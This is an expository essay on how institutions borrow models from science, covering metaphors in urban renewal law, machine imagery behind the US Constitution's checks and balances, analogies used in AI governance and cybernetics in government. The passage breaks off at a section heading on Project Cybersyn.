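# Borrowed scientific models in institutional design and AI governance

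## What it means to borrow a model from a science

People who design governments, budgets and regulations have often borrowed their idea of the job from a science that was prestigious at the time. Writers on the US Constitution have described it as a machine whose parts hold one another in balance. In the early 1970s Chile's government tried to manage its nationalised industry with ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. People who now write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) speak of a race, compare the technology with nuclear weapons, and set legal thresholds using curves fitted to experimental data. In each case, people took a way of thinking from a field where it had worked well and applied it to one where it was unclear whether it would fit.

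### Metaphor, analogy and model

A metaphor describes one thing in the words of another. An analogy is a claim that two things are similar enough to predict or explain something about one from the other. Lawyers sometimes distinguish the two, but Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, uses the words more or less interchangeably because cognitive science research suggests that people process both in similar ways.

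The field a comparison comes from is its source, and the thing it describes is its target. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson popularized these terms in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). Their stock example is argument as war, where war is the source and argument is the target. People use the language of war to describe arguments when they attack a position, defend a claim, shoot down a point, or win or lose. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, stresses that such mappings highlight some aspects of the target and obscure others. Two people who think of their disagreement as a war will notice who is ahead but may miss that they are working something out together. Stone lists many of Lakoff and Johnson's critics. Some object that the two relied on intuition to compile their catalogue of metaphors, others that the catalogue leans towards Western, English-speaking cultures.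 Neither objection does much to weaken the basic point that metaphors direct attention selectively.

The philosopher Max Black had made that point earlier, in work he collected in 1962. He thought a metaphor shapes how we see its subject. Someone who calls a man a wolf sorts what they know about him through common beliefs about wolves, which draws attention to his fierceness and away from his taste in music. An older tradition treated a metaphor as a substitute for a literal phrase, so that calling a man a lion was a showy way of calling him brave.

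In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the analogy between a model and its subject into three parts. Physicists, for example, pictured a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The properties that balls and molecules share, such as moving and colliding, form the positive analogy. Properties known to differ, such as the colours that balls have and molecules lack, form the negative analogy. Properties nobody has checked yet form the neutral analogy, and Hesse thought these made a model worth having because they gave researchers something to test. A physicist can test them one at a time in a laboratory. An official who borrows the same sort of model for an institution takes on the unchecked properties too, but usually has no laboratory in which to test them.

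A borrowed model is a set of parts and relations that someone takes from a science and uses to describe or design an institution. A blind spot is something that matters to a decision but that the model has no term for. Blind spots differ from ordinary errors because an analyst can correct a wrong number by measuring again, but nobody measures something that has no place in the model.

### Housing as a disease and housing as a community

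The classic example is Donald Schön's *Generative metaphor* (1993, first published in 1979), which compares two stories that planners told about slums. In one story the slum was diseased, and in the other it was a natural community under threat. Schön argued that the difficulty in social policy lies more in setting the problem than in solving it. By the time people compare solutions, they have already ruled out most of them through the story they tell about the problem.

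A planner who sees a district as diseased expects the trouble to spread and get worse if nobody treats it. A surgeon cuts out diseased tissue and some healthy tissue around it, because anything left behind may start the disease again. The planner likewise looks for the edge of the infection and clears everything inside. Another planner might see the same streets as a community, made of ties and habits that took years to form and that outsiders can easily break. That planner repairs the houses and leaves the people where they are.

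The remedy looks obvious to each planner. Schön called carrying a whole perspective from one domain to another "generative metaphor", and according to the Union of International Associations' summary *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, he considered this sense of obviousness its hallmark. He called the step from describing a situation to recommending an action the "normative leap", a term quoted in Laetus in Praesens' *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration*. In his view, more facts will not settle a quarrel between the two planners, because each has already picked out the facts that suit their story.

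The comparison of slums to disease reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Berman v. Parker* (1954). Congress had passed a law in 1945 that let an agency in Washington, D.C. acquire land in "blighted" areas, by compulsory purchase if necessary, and sell or lease it for redevelopment. The owners of a department store in the southwest of the city sued, arguing that their building was not a dwelling and harmed nobody's health. The justices unanimously ruled against them. They cited experts who believed that the district had to be planned as a whole or it would become a slum again, "as though possessed of a congenital disease", and that removing only the offensive buildings would be a palliative. An "innocuous and unoffending" property could therefore be taken with the rest, much as a surgeon removes healthy tissue along with diseased tissue. But the justices' legal ground was that Congress and its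 agencies, not judges, decide what the public welfare requires, so it would be an overstatement to say that the metaphor decided the case.

Surveyors had found that 64.3% of the dwellings in the area were beyond repair, 57.8% had outside toilets and 60.3% had no bath. The opinion also gives percentages for electricity, wash basins and central heating. It records that 5,012 people lived there, 97.5% of them Black, but doesn't describe their relationships with one another. A planner who thought of the area as diseased would overlook those relationships.

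The sociologist Herbert Gans studied what such surveys left out by living in Boston's West End for eight months before its demolition began. According to The West End Museum's *Herbert Gans*, he concluded that planners had wrongly defined a poor but vibrant community as a slum. By then clearance was national policy. *Renewing Inequality* (Nelson, Cebul and colleagues, 2017) maps more than 300,000 families whom urban renewal projects displaced between 1955 and 1966.

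The community story is also incomplete. It leaves out plumbing, though more than half the households in the Washington district had to go outdoors to use a toilet. Not every resident belonged to a close-knit neighbourhood, either. Lindquist and Barresi note in *Ghetto Residents and Urban Politics* that even writers who defended these districts claimed such unity for only some ethnic groups. Schön wanted planners to spell out both metaphors, look for the places where each comparison fails, and build a new description that keeps features of each. His own example was a squatter settlement in a developing country.

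### A word, an equation, a procedure

Borrowing can go to different depths, and the depth affects how anyone might discover a mistake.

The shallowest way to borrow from a science is to take only a word. The word brings associations but no instructions, though it can still have large consequences. For more than a decade the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. LawAI credits that framing with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. Nobody can refute a word, however, so people can only point out that another word would have had different effects.

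An equation is a more demanding loan, because its variables have to stand for something that people can count. Economists who study trade use a formula modelled on Newton's law of gravitation:

$$T = A \cdot \frac{Y_1 Y_2}{D^{b}}$$

Here $T$ is the trade between two countries, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the sizes of their economies, $D$ is the distance between them, and $A$ and $b$ are numbers that economists estimate from data. In Newton's law the exponent on distance is 2. For trade it is usually near 1, so economists kept the form of the law but not its exponent. The formula at first had no term for a shared language or a common border. Economists noticed because some pairs of countries traded far more than it predicted, and they added the terms. People who use an equation that makes predictions have a fair chance of finding out what it lacks, if somebody compares the predictions with what happened.

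Borrowing from a science goes deepest when people in an institution adopt a procedure along with the model. Coyne, Snodgrass and Martin (1994) give an example from architecture. Researchers in computing treat many tasks as a search through a space of possible states. An architect who comes to see design as that kind of search may also adopt a routine of setting goals, defining the space of options, establishing decision points and putting the actions in order. When a government adopts such a routine, it sets up offices, forms and deadlines to carry it out, and staff can follow it for years without knowing where it came from.

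"Blight" began as a term for plant disease and became part of a legal procedure without ever being expressed as an equation. The Washington statute defined neither "slums" nor "blighted areas", yet it set a fixed procedure for dealing with blight. A commission drew up a plan for the whole area, the District's commissioners approved it after a public hearing, and an agency then bought or condemned the land and passed it on to redevelopers.

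### Where metaphors act on technology policy

Schön's planners were choosing a remedy for an existing problem. Maas argues that for a new technology the influence starts much earlier, and he distinguishes five stages.

In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of people with machines. Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with, never as thinking machines, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think".

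At the next stage, metaphors affect who studies the technology. For example, the likeness between software code and legal text led legal scholars to study how code affects people. Metaphors then affect the policy agenda, which is the set of issues officials take up at all. Campaigners helped bring about bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach has been less effective in the campaign against "killer robots".

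Once an issue is on the agenda, a comparison suggests which tools fit it. In early debates on nanotechnology, people compared it to asbestos and genetically modified crops. Officials who describe an AI system as a product will turn to product-safety law, which may not address risks that arise while a company is developing the system.

In the last stage, lawmakers draft laws and courts apply them. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Defenders of the technology answered that the models store no copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The choice of comparison matters because storing copies looks like infringement, while storing measurements may not.

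These examples illustrate the stages but are limited evidence for them. For several, Maas reports only that someone has argued for the link, and it is hard to know how Soviet computing would have developed under a philosophy more favorable to it.

In the LawAI report, Maas also surveys 55 analogies for AI, in five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an optimisation process, a "stochastic parrot" that repeats patterns without understanding), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a legal person), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). Maas notes what each analogy emphasises to policymakers. Those who think of AI as a field of science will want openness and sound benchmarks, while those who think of it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about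 rival states and proliferation. Calling AI a "black box" draws attention to how little anyone can see of a system's workings, and away from the people who made choices and value judgments in building it.

Maas does not rank the 55 analogies. He thinks a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for words, but too generous for equations, which can fail to fit the data, and for procedures, which can fail to work. His list also doesn't show which analogies made it into statutes, and research on that is patchy. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, mentions work on the EU's AI Act that found rather bland metaphors (journey, war, tool), but found no academic analysis of AI safety metaphors such as "guardrails".

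### What to ask of a borrowed model

Scientific models often have political origins, even though part of their appeal is that they seem to come from outside politics. "Law of nature" was a political and religious phrase before it was a scientific one, and it implied that the world was a realm whose ruler had issued commands. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, complained in 1686 that only a being with a mind can receive a law and act on it, so matter could obey one only in a figurative sense. Scientists were still drawing on the study of society in the 1870s, when James Clerk Maxwell, explaining the physics of gases, compared his method with that of statisticians who study populations. A reformer who appeals to the laws of nature in support of a constitution may be relying on an idea that began in politics and later gained a scientific reputation.

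Four questions help in examining any case: what people borrowed (a word, an equation or a procedure), what it changed in an institution or a law, what the borrowed model left out, and whether anyone noticed the omission in time. For Boston's West End the answer to the last question is no, since Gans published his book in 1962, when the neighbourhood was already gone.

Any study of borrowed models faces the difficulty that a metaphor may merely decorate a decision people made for other reasons. "Blight" may be an example. Pritchett (2003), in *The "Public Menace" of Blight*, traces the word from plant disease to the Chicago school of sociology, whose members studied cities as if they were living organisms, and then to a coalition of property developers, planners, housing reformers and politicians. The developers wanted large parcels of central land, but the Constitution allows government to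 take property only for "public use", and many lawyers doubted that resale to a developer qualified. Pritchett calls blight a "rhetorical device" for getting around that limit.

Renewal advocates never settled on a systematic test for blight, which supports his reading. A committee of President Hoover's 1931 housing conference defined a blighted area as one whose life "has been sapped". It conceded that some slums earned too much rent to fit the definition, but called those slums an even greater danger, which suggests that its judgment did not depend on the definition. The medical vocabulary also made prejudice sound scientific. Ernest Burgess, a leading member of the Chicago school, wrote of "disturbances of metabolism" in the city after Black migrants arrived from the South.

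But Pritchett does think the language had an effect. Advocates used it to win over legislators and judges, and state supreme courts from Washington to Maine accepted clearance. A metaphor can persuade listeners even when it played no part in the speakers' own reasoning. Experiments that vary only the wording of a problem have found modest shifts in the policies people prefer, so it is plausible that a metaphor influences listeners, but this doesn't establish that it influenced any particular decision. Better evidence would be a detail that no one's interests required and that only the model explains, or a case in which officials followed the model to a result they had not wanted.

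## Checks and balances: the US Constitution described as a machine

The US Constitution divides power among a Congress of two chambers, a president and the courts, and gives each ways to obstruct the others. For example, the president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Americans call these arrangements checks and balances, a phrase now so familiar that few people notice the comparison to a machine. In *Liberty, Metaphor, and Mechanism*, Wootton traces the words to English pamphlets of the 1690s. He argues that all but the most elementary parts of the idea of limited government came from comparing a constitution with a machine. If he is right, this borrowed model did a great deal of good.

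### From clockwork to a constitutional phrase

English had few words for machinery before the middle of the seventeenth century. The earliest known reference to a science of "mechanics" dates from 1648, and "machine" did not mean a device that applies power until 1673. Within 25 years the radicals John Trenchard, Walter Moyle and John Toland were using this vocabulary against King William III, who wanted to keep a professional army in peacetime, which they thought would threaten liberty. Trenchard and Moyle wrote in 1697 that they hoped to set "this machine of our government" in motion. A year later Trenchard called government "a mere piece of clockwork". He thought that once rulers and ruled had the same interests, "a rogue will as naturally be hanged as a clock strike twelve". One critic mocked the group for "engineering in your studies".

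These writers had no good alternative to the word "machine". Until about 1730, "system" meant little more than a collection, so anyone who wanted to describe parts that act on one another had to talk about machines. Planners who called districts "blighted", by contrast, could have described them in plain terms.

In 1698 Moyle praised ancient Sparta's constitution, in which "each grand branch was a check upon the other". Toland described King, Lords and Commons in 1701 as "a mutual check and balance". John Adams, later US president, seems to have been the first to write "checks and balances", early in 1787. He was defending the state constitutions, since the Convention that drafted the federal one had not yet met. The phrase never occurs in James Madison's notes of that Convention, although delegates often spoke of checks. It spread in the debates over ratification. In Massachusetts Jonathan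 Smith introduced himself as a plain man who lived by the plough and made a short speech about checks and balances to his "brother ploughjoggers".

According to Wootton, Adams's phrase joined two traditions that earlier writers had kept apart. "Balance" belonged to the theory of mixed government, in which a king, nobles and commoners share power, while "check" belonged to the separation of powers, in which different people make the laws, carry them out and judge cases. A check could mean a veto, the power to examine what officials had done and call them to account, or a delay. Critics of second chambers preferred the word "clog".

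Adams later counted eight balances in the federal Constitution:

- the states and the federal government
- the House of Representatives and the Senate
- the executive and the legislature
- the judiciary and all the other powers
- the Senate and the president, in appointments and treaties
- the people and their representatives
- the state legislatures and the senators they chose
- the people and the electors who chose the president

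He meant the list as a complaint about "all this complication of machinery". The last three items set voters or legislatures against the people they had chosen, a kind of balance that ancient writers did not describe.

### Scales, clocks and steam engines

The Greek historian Polybius and most of his readers before the eighteenth century thought of a balance as a pair of scales. Scales are a poor model of stability, because a slightly heavier weight in one pan sends it down and nothing brings it back up. Jonathan Swift saw in 1701 that somebody would have to keep adjusting the weights. He pictured three powers as two pans and a hand that holds the scales. In this model, politics depends on the holder having the skill to shift support from one side to the other and knowing when to do it.

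Adams wanted three independent powers, because he thought that two weights would always be unsteady. Textbooks of his day did cover three-way balances. Suppose that three strings meet at a knot and that each runs over a pulley to a hanging weight. Weights of 3, 4 and 5 pounds will hold the knot still if the strings to the two lighter ones form a right angle, since their combined pull is then

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

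and the heaviest weight pulls exactly the other way. The three powers therefore need not be equal, which mattered to writers who expected the legislature to be the strongest. But Adams seems to have believed that three weights are inherently steadier than two, and that was a mistake. Wootton suspects the classroom apparatus, in which nothing moved until a weight had overcome the friction of all the pulleys.

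The speed governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788 corrected their speed automatically. The engine turns an upright shaft that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the balls sink and the valve opens. Any departure from the right speed therefore produces its own correction. A good clock keeps regular time, but it has no mechanism to detect that it is ten minutes slow.

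Wootton finds the same loop in *The Constitution of England* (1771) by the Genevan writer Jean Louis de Lolme. De Lolme expected voters to elect wealthy men who would be jealous of the ministers in power. These men would notice any growth in the ministers' authority before the public did and raise the alarm. The public would respond, and politicians would have to take account of this at the next election. De Lolme compared the representatives to barometers. Wootton thinks a thermostat is a better comparison, because a barometer has no effect on the weather, while a warning in parliament can change what ministers do.

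Wootton considers this the important idea, and thinks people who talk about checks and balances today usually miss it. He argues that people feel secure in their liberties because they believe the political system will correct bad decisions in time, a belief that the image of a pair of scales gives them no reason to hold. The loop also allows change. Wootton reads Madison as imagining something like a market, which keeps settling into new positions and never returns to an old one.

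The dates fit awkwardly with Wootton's claim that the developed form of the idea depended on some practical acquaintance with feedback mechanisms, machines that measure their own output and correct it. De Lolme published 17 years before Watt's governor, and the Convention met the year before it. The earliest direct comparison Wootton knows of between a constitutional device and a self-regulating machine was made by the French politician Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès in September 1789. England already had windmills that turned themselves into the wind, so de Lolme could have used one as his example, but he chose a barometer. The idea of self-correcting politics probably developed alongside self-correcting machines rather than from them. Feedback became a general theory only in the twentieth century, with cybernetics, and Wootton admits that calling Madison the founder of "political cybernetics" is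 an anachronism. He also criticises another historian for reading checks and balances into a 1643 treatise that hardly mentions them, but his own reading of Madison runs a similar risk.

### Planning for bad office-holders

Philip Hunton's treatise shows how people discussed limits on power before they commonly described government as a machine. Hunton wanted each part of the government to restrain the others from excess, but he treated this as a question of duty, asking who had the right to resist a king and when they were obliged to.

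Trenchard and his friends could not attack William's character. They accepted him as the lawful king, and such an attack would have made them sound like supporters of James II, whom he had replaced. So they argued that good rulers would sooner or later give way to bad ones, and that the arrangement under which both governed was what counted in the long run. Trenchard later wrote that experience had taught people to judge men by how they were likely to behave, not by how they should. The mechanical language suited their political needs, much as the language of disease suited property developers in American cities. It also let them ask a better question, because people can compare two constitutions without knowing who will hold office under either.

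Madison answered the question with a design in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787–88 to win support for the Constitution. He wanted the parts of the government to keep one another in place, and he rejected the idea of an outside body to supervise them. The members of each department needed the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in the fifty-first essay. A president who vetoes a bill because it would shrink his own office may protect the public without meaning to. Trenchard had wanted "disgrace, torture, and death" for officials who betrayed their trust, whereas Madison expected rivalry for power and position to be the main restraint.

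Some contemporaries doubted that the branches could check each other. In the older theory of mixed government, each part had its own source of power, since nobles owned land and kings commanded soldiers. The American branches all drew their power from the same people, so it was unclear what would enable one branch to stop another. Opponents called the proposed safeguards "checks on paper". Madison's answer depended on office-holders caring about the powers of their own office.

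The machine comparison could also support a design unlike Madison's. In *Common Sense* (1776), Thomas Paine used it to argue against constitutional checks. He reasoned that one wheel sets all the others in motion, so the power with the most weight will govern, and the rest can only slow it down. Paine preferred a single legislative chamber. He and Adams both thought of government mechanically but reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that their politics influenced those conclusions more than the mechanics did.

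### How Newtonian was the Constitution?

The best-known account of the Constitution's scientific origins came from Woodrow Wilson, who wanted to change how people read the document. He set it out in *Constitutional Government in the United States* (1908), when he was president of Princeton University, and used it again in his 1912 presidential campaign. In *The New Freedom* (1913), the book that came out of that campaign, Wilson said that Newton's theory had dominated the framers' thinking. He said they built a government as they would have built an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, and that "the Constitution was founded on the law of gravitation". He said that readers could see this on every page of *The Federalist*, whose writers, in his telling, presented Congress, the president and the judiciary as a sort of imitation of the solar system.

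John Dickinson of Delaware brought up the solar system at the Convention on 7 June 1787, when the delegates were deciding who should choose the Senate. He proposed the state legislatures, while James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted the people to elect senators in districts. The Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention* gives three delegates' notes of the exchange. According to Madison, Dickinson compared the national system to the solar system, with the states as planets that should be free to follow their own orbits, and accused Wilson of wishing to extinguish them. Wilson replied that he had no such wish, but that he did not expect planets to warm or light the sun.

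The other two note-takers remembered the image differently. Robert Yates wrote that the national council would light up the whole, like a sun. Rufus King described the planets as "repelled yet attracted". In Newton's theory, however, gravity only attracts, and a planet stays in orbit because it is moving sideways as it falls. Madison and Yates also disagree about what Dickinson wanted. Madison recorded him warning that 13 small streams would unite into one great current with nothing to oppose it, while Yates recorded him favouring the union of the streams into a respectable river.

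In all three versions the planets are the states, so the comparison doesn't describe the three branches that Woodrow Wilson wrote about. It probably had little effect on the vote either. Dickinson had already given his practical reasons: state governments would express the sense of the states better than the people at large, and they would pick men of rank and property, as much like the House of Lords as possible. The delegates approved his motion unanimously. State legislatures chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment gave that power to voters in 1913.

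Astronomy was a popular source of debating points for both sides in the debates over ratification. The Epoch Times' *The ideas that formed the Constitution, Part 17* (2023), an essay that defends the Newtonian reading, quotes Charles Carroll of Maryland, who came closest to Woodrow Wilson's version. Carroll wrote that the three federal powers balance one another, then described planets that attract and repel. But he too used orbits to describe the states and the federal government. In Massachusetts, opponents of the Constitution said that nature itself suggested annual elections. James Bowdoin answered that a year on Uranus, the most recently discovered planet, lasts about eighty of ours. Charles Turner replied that elections might become that rare if people gave up annual ones.

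The same essay calls the procedure for amending the Constitution "all very Newtonian". There are two ways to propose an amendment and two ways to ratify one, and ratification requires three-quarters of the states. This symmetry doesn't show that the drafters had Newton in mind, and the three-quarters threshold doesn't come from any law of physics.

The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen examined the evidence in 1995, and his conclusions count against Woodrow Wilson's view. According to Kirkus Reviews (1995), Cohen found that Adams believed he was drawing on Newton's laws of motion when he wrote about balance, but that the right comparison was with statics, the study of forces in equilibrium. Archimedes had worked out the theory of balanced weights some 1,900 years before Newton published. One of Adams's mistakes concerned Newton's third law, which says that when one body pushes another,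 the other pushes back equally hard. These two pushes act on different bodies, so they cannot cancel. Balance requires opposing forces on the same body, as with the knot and its three strings.

Adams made these mistakes in a dispute with Benjamin Franklin, who favoured a legislature with one chamber, while Adams wanted two. A review on the blog Diagonal Argument, also titled *Science and the Founding Fathers*, says that Adams brought the scientific analogies into the argument, and treats this as a sign of science's prestige. Cohen took a similar view in a passage quoted by Robotham (1995) in another review titled *Science and the Founding Fathers*. He says the founders took metaphors from science because it represented "knowledge that was certain". Prestige gives people a good reason to mention physics even when they don't use it to work anything out.

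Madison fits the Newtonian story no better. According to Kirkus Reviews, Cohen found that Madison's scientific images in *The Federalist* were largely medical, such as a "nerveless empire" and an "ailing government". "Largely" may be a little strong, since Madison also called representation a "great mechanical power", and the publisher of Cohen's *Science and the Founding Fathers* mentions references to physics and chemistry as well as the life sciences. Because Madison used both medical and mechanical images, he was probably not working from a single model.

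Foley (1990), in *Laws, Men and Machines*, defends a version of the Newtonian reading that largely avoids these objections. He argues that a mechanical tradition still shapes, almost by instinct, how people think about and judge American politics. A commentator who complains that Congress has grown too weak and that someone must restore the balance is thinking in that tradition. Foley could be right even if Adams got his physics wrong, because people can adopt a way of describing something long after it was made. But this habit is not evidence of where the framers got their design.

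People can thus credit a constitution with a scientific origin after the fact, and they have reasons to do so. If the framers had copied Newton, their work was based on outdated science, and Woodrow Wilson could call for a reading of the Constitution that suited the age of Darwin. The Epoch Times essay assumes the same Newtonian origin but presents it as a reason to admire the Constitution.

Adams defended his insistence on three powers with an argument about weights, but he would have arrived at three without the physics. England already had a king, Lords and Commons, and Montesquieu had already divided government into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. The number of powers was the most promising candidate for a detail that only the physics explains.

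### Parties

Madison's design works only if politicians are ambitious on behalf of their own branch. Parties give them another loyalty. A president and members of Congress from the same party tend to win and lose elections together, so a senator who would investigate a president from the other party may protect one from their own. The Constitution doesn't mention parties, and a diagram of its branches looks the same whether or not one party controls them all.

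The omission first caused trouble in the Electoral College, the last of Adams's eight balances. Each elector cast two votes for president without ranking them, and the runner-up became vice president. This system makes sense if electors are independent judges of character. In 1796 it gave Adams his chief opponent, Thomas Jefferson, as vice president. In 1800 the electors from Jefferson's party voted with such discipline that he tied with his running mate, Aaron Burr, at 73 votes each, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, gave electors separate votes for the two offices. Americans fixed this fault quickly because nobody could overlook a tied election. No comparable event exposes the problem when one party holds both Congress and the presidency and its members stop checking one another.

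In Britain, parties have joined the legislature and executive much more thoroughly. Writing in the early 2000s, Wootton found no effective division between the two. The electoral system tended to give one party control, and the second chamber could not block laws that the governing party had promised in its manifesto. Such a government can act more easily, for good or ill, and Wootton grants that proper checks would make it weaker and less able to "deliver".

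Some people who thought about government in this way had considered parties, though. Edward Spelman, who translated Polybius in 1743, wrote the first unambiguous defence of party in English. Most writers before him thought that a nation had one common interest, so at least one of any two parties must be working against it. Spelman replied that free governments had always had parties and always would. He thought the Greek cities had lost their liberty when one party wiped out the other, and that having two parties had done no harm. Ministers who know that their opponents will expose and exaggerate every error become more careful.

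Spelman's argument did not depend on party leaders being honest. He thought followers want certain policies while leaders want office, which gives leaders a stronger reason to attack the government than concern for the public would. But he also saw that leaders on both sides expect to govern one day, so neither side is eager to limit what a government can do. His evidence was the Septennial Act, which allowed seven years between elections. Politicians never repealed it, though he believed the whole nation would gain from annual elections. De Lolme added that voters stop trusting a politician who rises too far, for example from the Commons to the Lords, which makes room for new rivals.

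The Americans had access to this work. Adams quoted Spelman's translation of Polybius at length in 1787. Hamilton cited de Lolme with approval, and Wootton infers from similar arguments, without direct proof, that Madison had read de Lolme closely. Madison wrote that parties would disappear only in a general emergency or when liberty was gone.

Spelman describes a real check, but it works between a government and its opposition, while Madison's works between branches. When different parties hold Congress and the presidency, the two checks reinforce each other. When one party holds both, the checks inside the government weaken, and the country depends more on the opposition, the press and the next election. The model of a machine with separate branches leaves out this difference. Wootton's model of a self-correcting loop includes it, though the loop still needs a second party strong enough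 to win.

### Woodrow Wilson's living government

Woodrow Wilson objected to treating government as a machine at all. In *The New Freedom*, he wrote that government "is not a machine, but a living thing" and is "accountable to Darwin, not to Newton". He argued that no animal could survive with its organs set against one another as checks. Because the parts of a government had a common task, he thought their co-operation was indispensable and "their warfare fatal".

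Some of the problems Wilson wanted to explain were real. Most Americans, he said, now worked for large corporations, under laws written for business between individuals. In the chapter reprinted as *What is Progress?* (1913), he also described party bosses and the interests that employed them as an "invisible empire" above the forms of democracy. A person who looked only at the balance between president and Congress would miss that empire, because it influenced both. Wilson could also explain why a constitution should change as society does, which is difficult if the constitution is compared to a clock. He did not want to start afresh, and compared reform to rebuilding a house while the family still lives in it.

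Wilson's biology was no better than Adams's physics. Physiologists had known since the 1840s that one nerve slows the heart, and they later found others that speed it up. Muscles work in opposing pairs, such as those that bend and straighten the arm. Living things have many organs that check one another, and they would die without these checks. Wilson's account also differed from Darwin's theory, which explains how populations change when individuals vary and some leave more offspring than others. The United States has one federal constitution at a time, so there is no population for natural selection to work on. Wilson's description was closer to the body politic, a much older comparison, to which he attached Darwin's name.

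Wilson used Darwin to argue that government should adapt and do more, but the editors who reprint his chapter note that prominent conservatives and libertarians took "survival of the fittest" as a reason for government to stay out of the economy.

A more serious problem with the organism model is that it doesn't account for disagreement about ends. Citizens and parties disagree about what a government should do, which has no counterpart among the organs of a healthy body. If a government is one living thing with a common purpose, it is hard to see an opposition as anything but an illness, and hard to say who may decide what the purpose is. Spelman had given opponents a useful role, but Wilson ended his chapter by picturing Americans living together as in a "perfected, co-ordinated beehive", which has no opposition. Wilson also had less to offer on Trenchard's old problem, because close co-operation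 among the branches is welcome while good people run them but also removes obstacles for bad ones.

### Checks and balances for AI

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose extending checks and balances to AI. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that the systems are conscious or should be legal persons. Their "Madisonian architecture" combines local vetoes over AI deployments with central oversight bodies that can demand evidence. They warn that committees could multiply while decisions stall, and they leave open who should answer for harm. Enterprises build and own many of the AI systems, so two of the four actors may have the same interests, which would weaken the checks between them as political parties weakened Madison's.

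## Cybernetics in government: Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971–1973

The self-correcting loop that Wootton found in eighteenth-century politics became part of a general theory in 1948, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had worked on anti-aircraft guns, whose crews had to aim where a plane would be when the shell arrived. In 1943, they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued that the same analysis could cover the behaviour of machines and living things. Others soon applied cybernetics to companies and governments, and Chile's socialist government took it further than most.

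### How feedback control works

For example, someone sets a thermostat to a goal of 20°C. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the goal and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. Then it measures again, so the result of one correction determines the next. Watt's governor regulated the speed of a steam engine in the same way.

Delay can make a feedback loop fail even when every other part works. Suppose a warehouse should hold 100 tonnes of steel but has held 60 for some time. Each week the manager buys enough to close the gap shown in the latest report, or sells the surplus. With an up-to-date report, the stock reaches 100 in a week and stays there. If the report is a week old, it still shows 60 after the first delivery, so the manager buys another 40 tonnes. The weekly stock then runs 60, 100, 140, 140, 100, 60, 60, 100 and keeps cycling. A manager who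 closes only a quarter of the reported gap each week approaches 100 more slowly but doesn't overshoot.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described another limit in 1956, which he called the law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a controller has $R$ possible responses to $D$ possible disturbances, and that any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. Then at most $R$ disturbances can end in the same outcome, one for each response, so

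$$\text{number of outcomes} \ge \frac{D}{R}$$

If 12 kinds of breakdown each need a different remedy, a mechanic with only 3 remedies will end up with at least 4 kinds of result. To get a running machine every time, the mechanic needs all 12 remedies. This principle, Ashby's law of requisite variety, is a reason not to run an economy from the capital, because a few officials cannot have as many responses as the factories have problems. They can either filter what reaches them or leave most problems to people on the spot.

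### Government as communication

The political scientist Karl Deutsch brought cybernetics into the study of government. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener worked, and the two were friends who often talked at Deutsch's home, according to the introduction to Alker's *The powers and pathologies of networks* (2011). In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch suggested that political scientists should treat government less as a problem of power and more as one of steering. He complained that their models still relied on devices known by 1850.

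*Berechnendes Regieren* (Seibel, 2012) describes Deutsch's model of government as a loop. "Receptors" gather information about the country and the world. The filtered information goes to a decision centre, which compares it with memories of earlier actions and issues orders. The receptors then pick up the results as new information. Deutsch judged a government's steering by four quantities: how fast its problems change (load), how long it takes to respond (lag), how large its corrections are (gain) and how far ahead it can predict (lead). The manager of the steel warehouse made corrections that were too large given the lag.

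This changed what political scientists would look for. Deutsch described power as "the ability to afford not to learn", since a ruler who can impose decisions has less need to listen. He thought great empires may have fallen because they had too much power. He also suggested the history of revolutions could be written as a history of governments badly informed about their own countries.

Seibel reports that the book was received enthusiastically but had little direct effect on Western governments in the 1970s. Planners who tried to work out its programme in detail usually failed because people did not agree on what happiness or prosperity was, and feedback control does not help people agree on a goal.

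Wiener thought that nobody could understand a society without studying its messages, but he had doubts from the start, and in *Cybernetics* he wrote that some of his friends had false hopes for what the new ideas could do for society. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged him to work on social problems. He declined because the mathematics needs long runs of data collected under constant conditions, while social statistics cover short periods in which conditions change. Figures for the steel industry before and after a new way of making steel, for example, hardly belong in one series. People who study a society are also part of it and may change it by studying it, whereas astronomers don't change the stars they study. Two years later, he added a political worry, that a small group might use such machines to increase its control over everyone else.

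### Flores, Beer and the five levels

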